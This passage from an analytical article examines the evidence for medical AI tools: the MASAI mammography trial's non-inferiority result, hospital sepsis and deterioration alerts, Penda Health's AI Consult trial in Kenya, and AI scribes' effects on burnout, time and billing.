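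The trial's main outcome was therefore the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and a programme cannot lower their number by finding harmless tumours. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (January 2026), Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it.

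### Non-inferiority and the "12% reduction"

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin chosen in advance. This design suits a method with some other advantage, in this case fewer readings. The researchers set the margin at 20%, which would allow about 19 additional interval cancers among 53,000 women.

The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true ratios reasonably compatible with the data) from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so AI-supported reading narrowly passed the test. Showing that AI reduces interval cancers would have required the whole confidence interval to lie below 1.

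Many reports presented the result as a reduction anyway. *MASAI RCT* (2026), an announcement by Transpara's maker, ScreenPoint Medical, credited the software with contributing to a 12% reduction. AusDoc's headline, *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, made the same claim, and Live Science's *'A second set of eyes'* reported that AI had been shown for the first time to improve patients' outcomes.

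The AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but the trial cannot establish that AI was the reason. The data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. Even if AI had no effect, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about 41% of such trials. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the absolute difference as 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women, with a confidence interval from 0.70 fewer to 0.28 more.

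The trial was too small to settle the matter. By the sample-size rule, a trial with 53,000 women per group and an average rate of 1.65 per 1,000 has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 per 1,000, a reduction of around 40%. If the true reduction is 0.21 per 1,000, a trial of this size would detect it only about one time in eight. Raising that chance to 80% would take around 600,000 women per group.

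Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quoted Gommers and colleagues acknowledging that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Five days later Hall (2026), in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI*, nevertheless described the decreases as "significant".

The trial did find a statistically significant improvement in sensitivity, from 73.8% to 80.5%. Sensitivity here is the share of screen-detected and interval cancers that were found at screening, which was 262 of 355 without AI and 338 of 420 with it. Finding more cancers at screening raises this figure even if interval cancers do not fall. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the group without AI did, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra detection that the researchers had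 already reported, and some of those extra tumours might never have caused symptoms.

Over the two years, doctors diagnosed 65 more cancers in the AI group than in the other group, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number of women with tumours at the start. If AI mostly found cancers earlier, radiologists should find fewer in the AI group than in the other at the next screening, but MASAI covered only one screening round.

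The case for adopting the system does not depend on a reduction in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, calls the reduction nonsignificant but concludes that the trial's results confirm a role for AI in screening. That is reasonable for programmes like Sweden's, where AI saved 48,444 readings in the trial and the results make a large increase in missed cancers unlikely.

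### Money, data and the power to randomise

US insurers paid for the use of CAD whether or not it helped. Public funding also supported the research by Lehman and colleagues, but the results came 13 years after Medicare raised its payments for CAD. In Sweden, the government, the Swedish Cancer Society and a confederation of regional cancer centres funded the trial, and the researchers reported that the funders had no part in its design or analysis.

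Both countries had the data to link mammograms with later cancers. But US clinics decided whether to buy CAD, so researchers who later compared the results had to adjust for differences between the women and could only partly account for differences between radiologists. Medicare might have avoided this problem by introducing the extra payment in randomly chosen regions first. The Swedish sites controlled how they read each mammogram, and their shared image archive could assign women at random. Even so, many Swedish regions had begun to introduce AI by the time the interval cancer results came out, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

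The two studies tested different technologies in different roles, so their different results do not show that AI works better in Sweden. The older US software marked suspicious areas for a radiologist who usually read mammograms alone. Transpara, a more recent system, also determined which mammograms went to a second radiologist. US radiologists recalled about 9% of women for more tests and Swedish radiologists recalled about 2%, so the low rate of false alarms in MASAI may not carry over to the United States.

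MASAI used version 1.7 of Transpara, and its results may not fully apply to newer versions. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with version 2.1 on past mammograms. Version 2.1 gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. For interval cancers, which radiologists had not found at screening, the share was 44.5% with version 2.1 and 45.0% with version 1.7.

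## Sepsis and deterioration alerts in hospitals

Hospital alert systems use a patient's record to estimate the risk of sepsis or some other sudden decline, and warn staff when that risk is high. Researchers have studied their effects with designs ranging from before-and-after comparisons to randomised trials. Most estimates favour the alerts, but the weaker designs could show an improvement even if the alerts did nothing.

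### How Epic's sepsis model spread

Alert software combines vital signs, laboratory results and other data into a score. Epic's sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 minutes. When the score reaches a set threshold, the system notifies a nurse, a doctor or a rapid response team (critical care staff who go to deteriorating patients on ordinary wards). The staff then decide whether to give antibiotics, move the patient to intensive care or do nothing.

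Sepsis is hard to recognise and early treatment matters, so it seemed a good target for prediction. US hospitals had other reasons to adopt Epic's sepsis model, since federal agencies judge them on their sepsis rates and many already used the record system it came with. *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) notes that Epic also gave hospitals incentives to use its algorithms. Hundreds of hospitals were using the model by the time independent researchers published a large test of it, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

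That test, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021), applied Epic's model to 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. The model had an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63. This is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1.

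Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays, of which 843, or about one in eight, involved sepsis. It missed the other 1,709 sepsis cases, or 67%. Clinicians gave timely antibiotics to 660 of the 843 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged. That leaves 183 whose treatment an alert could have sped up, or about one in 38 of all those flagged.

Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.76 and 0.83. Much of the gap between that and the Michigan team's result comes from how each side defined sepsis and its onset. Epic's developers used billing codes to identify cases and counted sepsis as starting when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, said Epic had in effect trained the model to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. The Michigan team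 used a clinical definition and left out alerts that came after a clinician had acted.

Later tests of the first model gave AUROCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Epic has since replaced that model. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2026) found AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second version at four health systems, though most of its alerts were still false.

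None of these tests measured whether patients did better with the alerts. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* reviewed 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in emergency care, and only three looked at what happened to treatment or patients.

### Before and after the alerts

*Real-world impact of a sepsis early detection model integrated into clinical workflow* (2026) compared patients treated before and after clinicians in one health system could see the scores from Epic's sepsis model. Using data from the earlier patients, the researchers estimated that 1.82% of the later patients would have died without the alerts, while 1.21% actually died.

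The alerts alone could not plausibly have caused such a large reduction. About one in three patients who die in a US hospital has sepsis, according to federal figures cited by the University of Michigan. If the same was true here, the alerts would have had to prevent nearly every sepsis death to lower total deaths by a third.

The two periods also covered different seasons. The earlier ran from June 2023 to August 2024 and included a whole winter. The later ran from 21 August to 26 December 2024, so it missed January and February, when respiratory infections are common. Hospital encounters fell from about 195 a day to 111, which suggests that the kinds of patients differed too. Recorded sepsis also became less common, although one would expect a sepsis alert to help clinicians recognise more cases.

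RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, studied 23,132 high-risk patients at 11 hospitals to evaluate the Epic Deterioration Index, which estimates the risk of serious decline from any cause. Mortality among these patients fell from 23.1% to 18.6% after the hospitals introduced the alerts, according to Rutgers Health's *RWJBarnabas Health and Rutgers Researchers Find AI Tool Helps Detect Patients*.

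Those two rates imply a 24% reduction in the odds of death, but the reduction was 18% after the researchers adjusted for the patients' risk. About a quarter of the apparent improvement therefore reflected differences between the patients. The adjustment could not account for differences missing from the records or for improvements in care that would have happened anyway.

The result also depends on who counts as high-risk. If nurses began to record vital signs more often after their training, the software would pick up more brief abnormal readings and add patients who were never in much danger to the high-risk group. The group's death rate would then fall even if the alerts saved nobody.

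*Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* combined 18 studies and found a 19% lower risk of death with alerts. That average is more precise than any single study's estimate, but it keeps any bias the studies share.

### Fast and slow responses to TREWS

Changes over time are less of a problem in the main study of TREWS, a machine-learning sepsis alert, because it compared patients from the same period. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026) summarises the results for 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. When a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1).

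But clinicians decided how quickly to respond, and their reasons may be related to the patient's chances of survival. A doctor who already suspects sepsis will confirm an alert quickly, and would probably have treated the patient quickly even without it. Patients with unusual symptoms may wait longer and also be more likely to die. A late confirmation can also mean the ward was short of staff.

The study is better evidence for responding promptly to alerts than for installing TREWS, because every patient in the comparison had an alert. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that clinicians did use the system, entering an evaluation for 89% of its 31,591 alerts. One hospital had used an older alert system before TREWS, but the researchers could not compare the two systems' accuracy because they had no records of the old alerts.

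### CHARTwatch and its comparison wards

St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto introduced CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert developed by its own staff and university researchers, on its general medicine wards in late 2020. Verma, Stukel and colleagues (2024) compared deaths there before and after the launch. They also ran a difference-in-differences analysis using the cardiology, respirology and nephrology wards, which did not receive alerts. The software scored past patients and those on the comparison wards, so the researchers could identify patients who would have triggered an alert. They excluded deaths in palliative care.

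| Patients | Deaths before | Deaths after | Adjusted relative risk (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, wards with alerts | 2.1% | 1.6% | 0.74 (0.55–1.00) |
| All, comparison wards | 2.1% | 1.9% | 0.89 (0.63–1.28) |
| High-risk, wards with alerts | 10.3% | 7.1% | 0.69 (0.46–1.02) |
| High-risk, comparison wards | 10.6% | 10.4% | 0.98 (0.60–1.59) |

Unity Health Toronto's *CHARTWatch AI tool reduces risk of unanticipated death in hospitalized patients* (2024) reported a 26% reduction, based on the before-and-after comparison in the first row. But deaths also fell on the comparison wards, by 0.2 percentage points, compared with 0.5 points on the wards with alerts. The difference-in-differences analysis put the relative risk at 0.79, with a confidence interval from 0.50 to 1.24, so CHARTwatch may have done anything from halving the risk of death to raising it by about a quarter.

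The results for high-risk patients are more encouraging. Deaths fell mainly among patients who triggered the alerts and changed little among similar patients elsewhere, as would be expected if the alerts saved lives. However, these estimates are also imprecise.

The hospital did not have enough patients to settle the question, even with more than five years of records. The sample-size rule requires about 11,600 patients in each period to reliably detect a fall from 2.1% to 1.6%, but the general medicine wards had only 13,649 admissions across both periods. Difference-in-differences needs about twice as many patients in each of four groups, because it subtracts one uncertain change from another.

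The pandemic also complicates the comparison, because the earlier period was mostly before COVID-19 and the later one was entirely during it. Verma and colleagues excluded patients with COVID-19 or influenza. The comparison wards help only if the pandemic affected death rates equally on both kinds of ward. The SGEM (2024), an emergency medicine podcast, calculated that the before-and-after result would lose statistical significance if seven patients had different outcomes. It also noted that four of the researchers had invented CHARTwatch and could acquire a stake in the company that bought it.

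### Patients on either side of a threshold

In *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration*, Gallo, Shieh and colleagues (2024) used regression discontinuity to study the Epic Deterioration Index on four general medicine wards at Stanford. When a patient's score reached 65, the system alerted a nurse and a doctor, who met to discuss the patient.

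Of the 9,938 patients admitted to the wards, 963 had scores close enough to the threshold for the main analysis. At the threshold, the alert and meeting lowered the share of patients who needed an escalation of care by 10.4 percentage points (confidence interval 0.8 to 20.1). The researchers found no sudden change at the threshold in the patient characteristics they measured, which supports the comparison.

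The number of escalations is harder to interpret as an outcome because it can go up or down when care improves, which makes it a poor proxy for patients' health. An escalation was a call to the rapid response team, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest. A cardiac arrest is plainly bad for the patient, but the other two are decisions by staff. If the nurse and doctor dealt with a problem in their meeting instead of calling the team, escalations would fall whether or not the patient was better off. At RWJBarnabas, calls to the rapid response team for high-risk patients rose from 25.3% to 37.5% of stays, and the researchers saw this as part of how the alerts helped.

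The estimate also applies only to patients near the threshold. In the Yale New Haven hospitals that Edelson and colleagues studied, a threshold of 65 would have caught only about 30% of deteriorations.

### Randomised evidence

MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, randomised emergency department patients into two groups between August and December 2019. Epic's sepsis model recorded alerts for both groups, but staff saw them for only one. Contagion's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports the results for 598 patients. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours when staff could see the alerts and 3.0 hours when they could not. Over the next 28 days, patients whose alerts were visible spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 days for the other group.

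Yasir Tarabichi, who led the study, said the Michigan researchers had tested how well the model predicts sepsis, whereas he wanted to know whether doctors do better with it. The two results are compatible, because a model that misses many cases can still speed up treatment for some of those it catches, particularly in an emergency department, where staff have only just met the patient.

The trial was too small to measure an effect on deaths. Assuming the 14% average death rate from the pooled emergency studies, a trial of this size could reliably detect only a difference of about eight percentage points or more. The same staff treated both groups, which may have reduced the measured effect.

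A much larger trial tested CONCERN, an alert based on how nurses document their work. A worried nurse tends to check on a patient more often and write more notes than the rules require, and the software uses these patterns to estimate risk. It shows a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name. The trial randomised 74 wards and intensive care units in two US health systems, half to the icon and half to usual care, and ran for a year in each system (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024, *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*).

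In the trial, there were 181 deaths among 33,024 hospital encounters with the alert and 265 among 27,869 without it. After adjustment, the risk of death at any given time was 36% lower with the alert. NEJM Journal Watch gives the death rates as 0.55% and 0.95%, or one death averted for every 250 patients. Stays were also about 9% shorter with the alert.

The study by Rossetti and colleagues is the strongest evidence that a hospital alert can save lives, but the size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. One is that the researchers followed each patient only until the first bad event, such as death, sepsis or an unplanned transfer to intensive care, so their count leaves out patients who died after one of the other events. Unplanned transfers were 25% more common with the alert, so some deaths in the alert group may have gone uncounted. This is unlikely to explain the whole difference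 in deaths, because nearly all of the additional patients transferred would have had to die.

Patients also moved between units with and without the alert. The researchers assigned each death to the unit where the patient had spent most of the 12-hour shift in which they died. If a patient spent a week on a ward with the alert and died soon after moving to one without it, the death could be counted under usual care.

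Finally, the confidence interval may be too narrow. The ratio of the two death risks was 0.64, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.78. The interval would have been about as narrow if the researchers had randomised individual patients instead of units, although they report accounting for similarities within units. The units averaged about 820 encounters each. If outcomes within a unit have a correlation of 0.001, the formula for clustered trials raises the upper limit to about 0.83. A correlation of 0.01 would raise it above 1, and the trial could not rule out that the alert has no effect.

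### Training, pagers and response teams

Hospitals rarely introduce an alert on its own. RWJBarnabas also trained its clinicians and had the software notify rapid response teams automatically. According to *From compute to care*, CHARTwatch paged doctors, showed each patient's risk in the tool doctors use to hand over patients, and emailed the senior nurses twice a day. At Stanford, the alert came with a meeting between nurse and doctor.

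Studies of such packages cannot show that the algorithm caused the effect. Stephen O'Mahony, a senior author of the RWJBarnabas study, said the benefit was "not produced by an algorithm but by the partnership around the algorithm". Kosmidis, Vlachopoulos and colleagues (2026) argue in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* that the model and the workflow around it should count as a single intervention.

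Evidence that a package of AI alerts, staff training and a response team works is enough for a hospital deciding whether to keep the whole package, but not for one deciding whether to spend its money on software or on a larger response team. Even a randomised trial cannot separate the alert's effect from the rest if one group gets the whole package and the other gets none of it. A hospital would have to give all its wards the training and the response team, then add the AI alert on a random half. The CONCERN trial came close to this, because the rules for responding to a deteriorating patient were the same in both groups.

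### When alerts change the data

Once staff act on alerts, the treatment they give changes the records that hospitals use to check the alerts' accuracy. Suppose an alert flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without treatment, and prompt treatment prevents 20 of those deteriorations. The records then show 20 deteriorations and 80 apparent false alarms, so the alert appears to be right 20% of the time instead of 40%. If treatment had prevented all 40, the alert would appear to have been wrong every time.

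The opposite error occurs when the definition of deterioration includes something staff do. If an alert prompts a nurse to call the rapid response team, and the call counts as a deterioration, the alert has caused the outcome it predicted. Edelson and colleagues suspect that this favoured Epic's score in an earlier study at Vanderbilt University, where clinicians may have known the score when they decided whether to call.

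A hospital can avoid both errors by running the software silently before launch, or by continuing to hide the alerts for a random group of patients after launch. If it checks accuracy only after launch, on all its patients, it could switch off an effective alert, because when treatment prevents the predicted deterioration, the alert looks like a false alarm.

### A simple score as the comparison

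Edelson and colleagues compared six scores on 362,926 hospital encounters at Yale New Haven Health's seven hospital campuses. One was the National Early Warning Score (NEWS), which assigns points to a patient's vital signs and can be added up by hand by a nurse. They counted a death on a ward or a direct transfer to intensive care as a deterioration. The table shows the results for NEWS, Epic's score and eCART, a newer machine-learning model, at the lower of the two alert thresholds they examined.

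| Score | AUROC | Encounters with an alert | Deteriorations caught (of 16,693) |
|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | 0.895 | 73,761 | 13,989 |
| NEWS | 0.829 | 115,301 | 14,055 |
| Epic Deterioration Index | 0.808 | 121,471 | 13,685 |

NEWS detected more deteriorations than Epic's score while producing fewer alerts, and it had the higher AUROC at all seven campuses. At the higher threshold, half of the patients who deteriorated had triggered a NEWS alert at least eight hours earlier, compared with at least one hour earlier for Epic's score.

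This ranking is not settled. In two of three earlier academic studies, Epic's score appeared to do better than NEWS. The research team included someone from AgileMD, which makes eCART and competes with Epic. The study measured accuracy, so it cannot show which score would save more lives.

A useful test of Epic's score would compare patient outcomes when staff use it with outcomes when they use NEWS, which is publicly available. RWJBarnabas compared patients treated after the alerts were introduced with those treated before, and the Stanford study compared patients on either side of the threshold. Neither shows whether the same staff would have done as well with NEWS. Edelson and colleagues recommend NEWS as the standard comparison for accuracy, and the case for using it in studies of outcomes is at least as strong.

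Few trials have compared an AI alert with a simpler one. Kosmidis and colleagues describe one that randomised 142 intensive care patients to a machine-learning sepsis alert or the hospital's existing rule-based alert. The death rate was 12.4 percentage points lower in the machine-learning group. A trial that small can detect only very large effects, so a statistically significant result is likely to exaggerate the true effect.

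Most hospitals have far too few patients for a trial that could detect a realistic difference in deaths. If 2.0% of patients die with NEWS and 1.9% with the AI alert, a trial needs about 306,000 patients in each group to detect the difference reliably, even before allowing for similarities between patients in the same ward. At the rate patients entered the Yale study, its seven campuses together would need about eight years to fill both groups. Epic's customers could do so much sooner if they ran the trial together.

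## Language models for note-taking and treatment advice in clinics

Clinics use language models to check clinicians' decisions and to write up visits. In Kenya, independent doctors judged that clinicians made better decisions with a tool that checks their work, but a randomised trial found no clear effect on whether patients recovered. In US trials of software that writes visit notes, clinicians were less exhausted and saved a modest amount of time, but the trials were not designed to measure patients' health.

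### What AI Consult does during a visit

Penda Health runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, which record about 400,000 visits a year. Most patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Officers often have no specialist to ask. Penda's tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic patient record. Whenever the officer finishes a field, such as the symptoms, diagnosis or prescription, the software sends the record so far to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The model's instructions include a summary of Kenyan treatment guidelines.

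The model responds with a colour. Green means it found no problem, and yellow offers advice that the officer can open or ignore. Red shows a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, but they can keep their original decision.

Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case where the tool seems to have helped. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy had a cold until a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri believes she would have sent him home without the alert. She may well be right, but nobody can know whether another clinician would have found the defect at his next visit.

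### Fewer errors in the notes

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) reported the first large study of AI Consult. OpenAI funded the study and helped to analyse it. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it.

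In the month before those results, clinicians who saw red alerts left almost as many unresolved as clinicians whose software hid them, and the 4% reduction in treatment errors could easily have been due to chance. Penda then coached its staff, appointed enthusiasts at each clinic and showed clinicians how they ranked against colleagues. The share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest.

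The physicians often disagreed about what counted as an error. When two of them rated the same visit, they agreed only modestly more often than they would by chance. The disagreement makes the ratings noisy but does not favour either group.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write more. By the end of the study, a typical note was about 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. If a clinician had always asked the right questions but recorded the answers only when using the tool, the physicians would have counted fewer errors even though the patient's care was the same.

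Penda also phoned patients eight days after their visit and reached fewer than four in ten. Of those it reached, 3.8% in the AI group and 4.3% in the group without AI said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### The randomised trial

A larger trial measuring patients' outcomes began four days after that study ended. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026 as *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. The Gates Foundation paid for the trial, and OpenAI gave Penda computing credits but had no part in the design or analysis. Wiens and Goldenberg found that most research on medical AI lacks this kind of study.

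The researchers randomised 103 clinical officers at 16 clinics, 52 to work with AI Consult and 51 without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety event such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants who didn't know which group each patient was in phoned the patients on days 3 and 14. Six Kenyan family physicians then decided which cases met the definition. The researchers lost touch with only 90 patients, so the results are much more complete than those of the earlier study.

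Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. But after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool. The result probably reversed because the groups were unevenly spread across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the patients in the AI group but only 9% of the others. The adjusted estimate is fairer, but its confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, which includes no effect. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the unadjusted failure rate was slightly higher with the tool.

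The six physicians also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. They did not know whether the clinician had used AI (NIHR Birmingham BRC, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, 2026). The table compares their ratings with some of the trial's other results. An odds ratio above 1 means the result was more common with the tool.

| Result | Adjusted odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
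|---|---|
| Physicians rated the diagnosis appropriate | 1.74 (1.28–2.36) |
| Physicians rated the treatment plan appropriate | 1.71 (1.25–2.34) |
| Correct use of antibiotics in patients with fever | 0.86 (0.48–1.55) |
| New diagnosis of high blood pressure | 0.85 (0.67–1.08) |
| Malnutrition diagnosed in children under five | 0.91 (0.50–1.64) |
| Treatment failure within 14 days | 0.77 (0.55–1.08) |

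The ratings improved clearly, but the middle rows show no clear improvement in specific decisions. Some of those comparisons involve only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a real improvement. Still, this pattern is what one would expect if AI Consult improved the notes more than the care.

Clinicians also ignored much of the advice. The physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts and considered 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of these cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%, and the physicians thought the clinicians' response was justified only 28% of the time. The trial added no incentives to use the tool, unlike the earlier study, in which the reduction in errors became clear only after Penda started coaching.

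The control group may have learned from AI Consult too. Penda's clinicians had used an earlier version in 2024, and some of the control group may have used the current one for weeks just before the trial. Korom and colleagues found that clinicians with the tool gradually made fewer of the mistakes that trigger red alerts. If the control group kept a similar improvement from earlier use, the trial would understate the difference between having AI Consult and never having had it.

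The tool appeared to save money. Antibiotics cost $0.15 less per patient with AI Consult (confidence interval $0.04 to $0.25), while running the model cost $0.04. Clinicians prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups, so those using the tool may have chosen cheaper ones. The researchers made this comparison after seeing the main results and looked at several types of drug, which raises the odds of a chance finding. The $0.04 excludes the cost of building and maintaining the software.

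### Was the benefit too small to see?

The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, which was more than the tool could plausibly achieve. Even if every failure resulted from a treatment error, 13% fewer errors would lower the failure rate only from 2.0% to about 1.7%. The earlier study's results came too late for the researchers to use them in setting the trial's size.

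A reduction of a tenth, from 2.0% to 1.8%, would be worth the price. A trial would need about 75,000 patients per group to detect it under the sample-size rule, before allowing for similarities between patients of the same clinician. Bilal Mateen, one of the trial's senior researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. The team decided not to extend the trial.

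Penda sees enough patients for a trial of that size, but it has too few clinicians. The trial's planners assumed that clustering would raise the required sample by half at 90 patients per clinician, which implies a correlation of about 0.006 between patients of the same clinician. At that correlation, each additional patient of the same clinician adds less information than the last, so 51 clinicians per group would never provide as much information as 10,000 unrelated patients, however long the trial ran. Detecting a reduction of a tenth would take more than 400 clinicians per group.

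The other explanation is that better decisions do little for patients who would recover anyway. Alastair Denniston, who worked on the trial, pointed out that much of primary care deals with illnesses that clear up by themselves. Judging by the earlier study's figures, physicians found treatment errors in more than half of visits without the tool, yet only about 4% of the patients Penda reached were not feeling better after eight days. Most of those errors therefore can't have stopped the patient from recovering.

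Some of them may have mattered in ways that a 14-day trial would miss. An unnecessary antibiotic contributes to drug resistance even if the patient feels fine, and untreated high blood pressure may do no noticeable damage for years.

The two explanations are compatible, since mild illness is a reason to expect a small effect, but they suggest different studies. Researchers need many more clinicians if the benefit is merely hard to detect, but they would do better to test the tool on sicker patients if mild illness leaves little to improve. Where treatment fails for 10% of patients, detecting a one-tenth reduction in failures takes about 14,000 patients per group rather than 75,000.

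### AI scribes and exhausted clinicians

An AI scribe records the conversation between a patient and a clinician and drafts the visit note, which the clinician corrects. By June 2025, 62.6% of US hospitals that used Epic's record system belonged to health systems that had adopted a scribe or were introducing one, according to *Ambient AI Tool Adoption in US Hospitals and Associated Factors* (2026). The first randomised trials of these scribes appeared only later that year.

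Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, randomised 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) to one of two scribes or to their usual way of working. Over two months, physicians with the scribe Nabla spent 9.5% less time on notes than the control group. Those with Microsoft's DAX Copilot saved 1.7%, which could be due to chance. Physicians used the scribes in only about a third of visits, so the effect of using one may be larger than the effect of having access to it.

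DAX and Nabla users both reported less burnout and a lighter workload than the control group. The improvements were about the same size, although DAX users saved little or no time. Perhaps a scribe makes a visit less tiring even when it doesn't speed up the paperwork. But the physicians knew which group they were in, and people who have just been given a promising tool may answer surveys more favorably.

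A trial led from the University of Wisconsin gave 66 clinicians another AI scribe in three waves, in random order. The scribe lowered exhaustion and detachment from others by 0.44 points on a five-point scale, according to Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial*. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports that 56.1% of clinicians had high exhaustion without the scribe and 35.4% had it with the scribe. Clinicians spent about 22 fewer minutes a day on notes. They also seemed to work half an hour less outside working hours, but that result was no longer statistically significant once the researchers removed the most extreme 3% of observations.

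*Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States* (Sucharitrak, 2026) found only one other randomised trial, which involved two scribes and also reported less burnout. Most of the evidence comes from weaker designs. *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, a before-and-after study of 263 clinicians, found that burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8% within 30 days. The trials suggest that such studies were right about the direction of the effect, though perhaps not its size.

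AI scribes save less time than their advertising implied. Microsoft claimed that DAX Copilot saves five minutes per visit, but studies reviewed in *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (Lobentanzer, 2026) measured less than one. *AI Scribes Linked to Modest EHR Time Reductions* (ReachMD, 2026) reports on a difference-in-differences study of 8,581 clinicians at five academic centres, in which AI scribes were linked to 16 fewer minutes of documentation for every eight hours of scheduled work. The study found no significant change in after-hours work and did not assess note quality or patients' health.

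Human scribes may save doctors more time than AI scribes do. Mass General Research Institute's *Ambient AI Scribes and Human Scribes Reduce Emergency Physician Documentation Burden* describes a study of emergency departments in which human scribes saved doctors 3.3 minutes per note, compared with 1.6 minutes for AI. Human scribes also cost more. At Wisconsin, where 556 clinicians now have the AI scribe, the number using remote human scribes has dropped from 250 to 35, which has cut costs by $4.4 million.

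### Why hospitals bought on satisfaction

Hospitals wanted relief for tired staff, and they could find out within weeks whether staff liked an AI scribe. After the Wisconsin trial, nearly all of the ten clinicians interviewed said they would be disappointed or consider leaving if the hospital took the scribe away. A manager trying to retain doctors has good reason to care about that. Measuring the effect on patients' health would take far longer, because better notes affect health only indirectly, through many intermediate steps.

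But satisfaction is a poor measure of time saved. In a study of 252 physicians that Lobentanzer reviewed, 86.5% believed a scribe had reduced their documentation time, but those who believed this were no more likely to have saved time. Some hospitals also have a financial interest in the product. Mass General Brigham, which reported less burnout among its clinicians, has invested in the scribe maker Abridge, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI reduces clinician burnout at Mass General Brigham, Emory*.

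Sellers increasingly promote AI scribes as a source of revenue. Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared 698 physicians who adopted a scribe with 867 who didn't. Adopters billed 5.8% more units of work a week, worth about $3,044 a year per physician. They saw 2.8% more patients, so about half of the increase came from billing more for each visit. The study was not randomised, so physicians who chose a scribe may have differed from the rest.

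Notes that record more of what happened can justify a higher charge. According to Advisory Board (2026), Caroline Pearson of the Peterson Health Technology Institute said that investors, insurers and health care providers privately agree that scribes have this effect. The size of the effect is hard to establish because charges were already rising. Trilliant Health's *Increased outpatient coding intensity following hospital adoption of AI-enabled scribing* reports that the share of office visits billed under one of the higher-paying codes rose from 38.5% in 2018 to 45.0% in 2023, mostly before hospitals adopted scribes.

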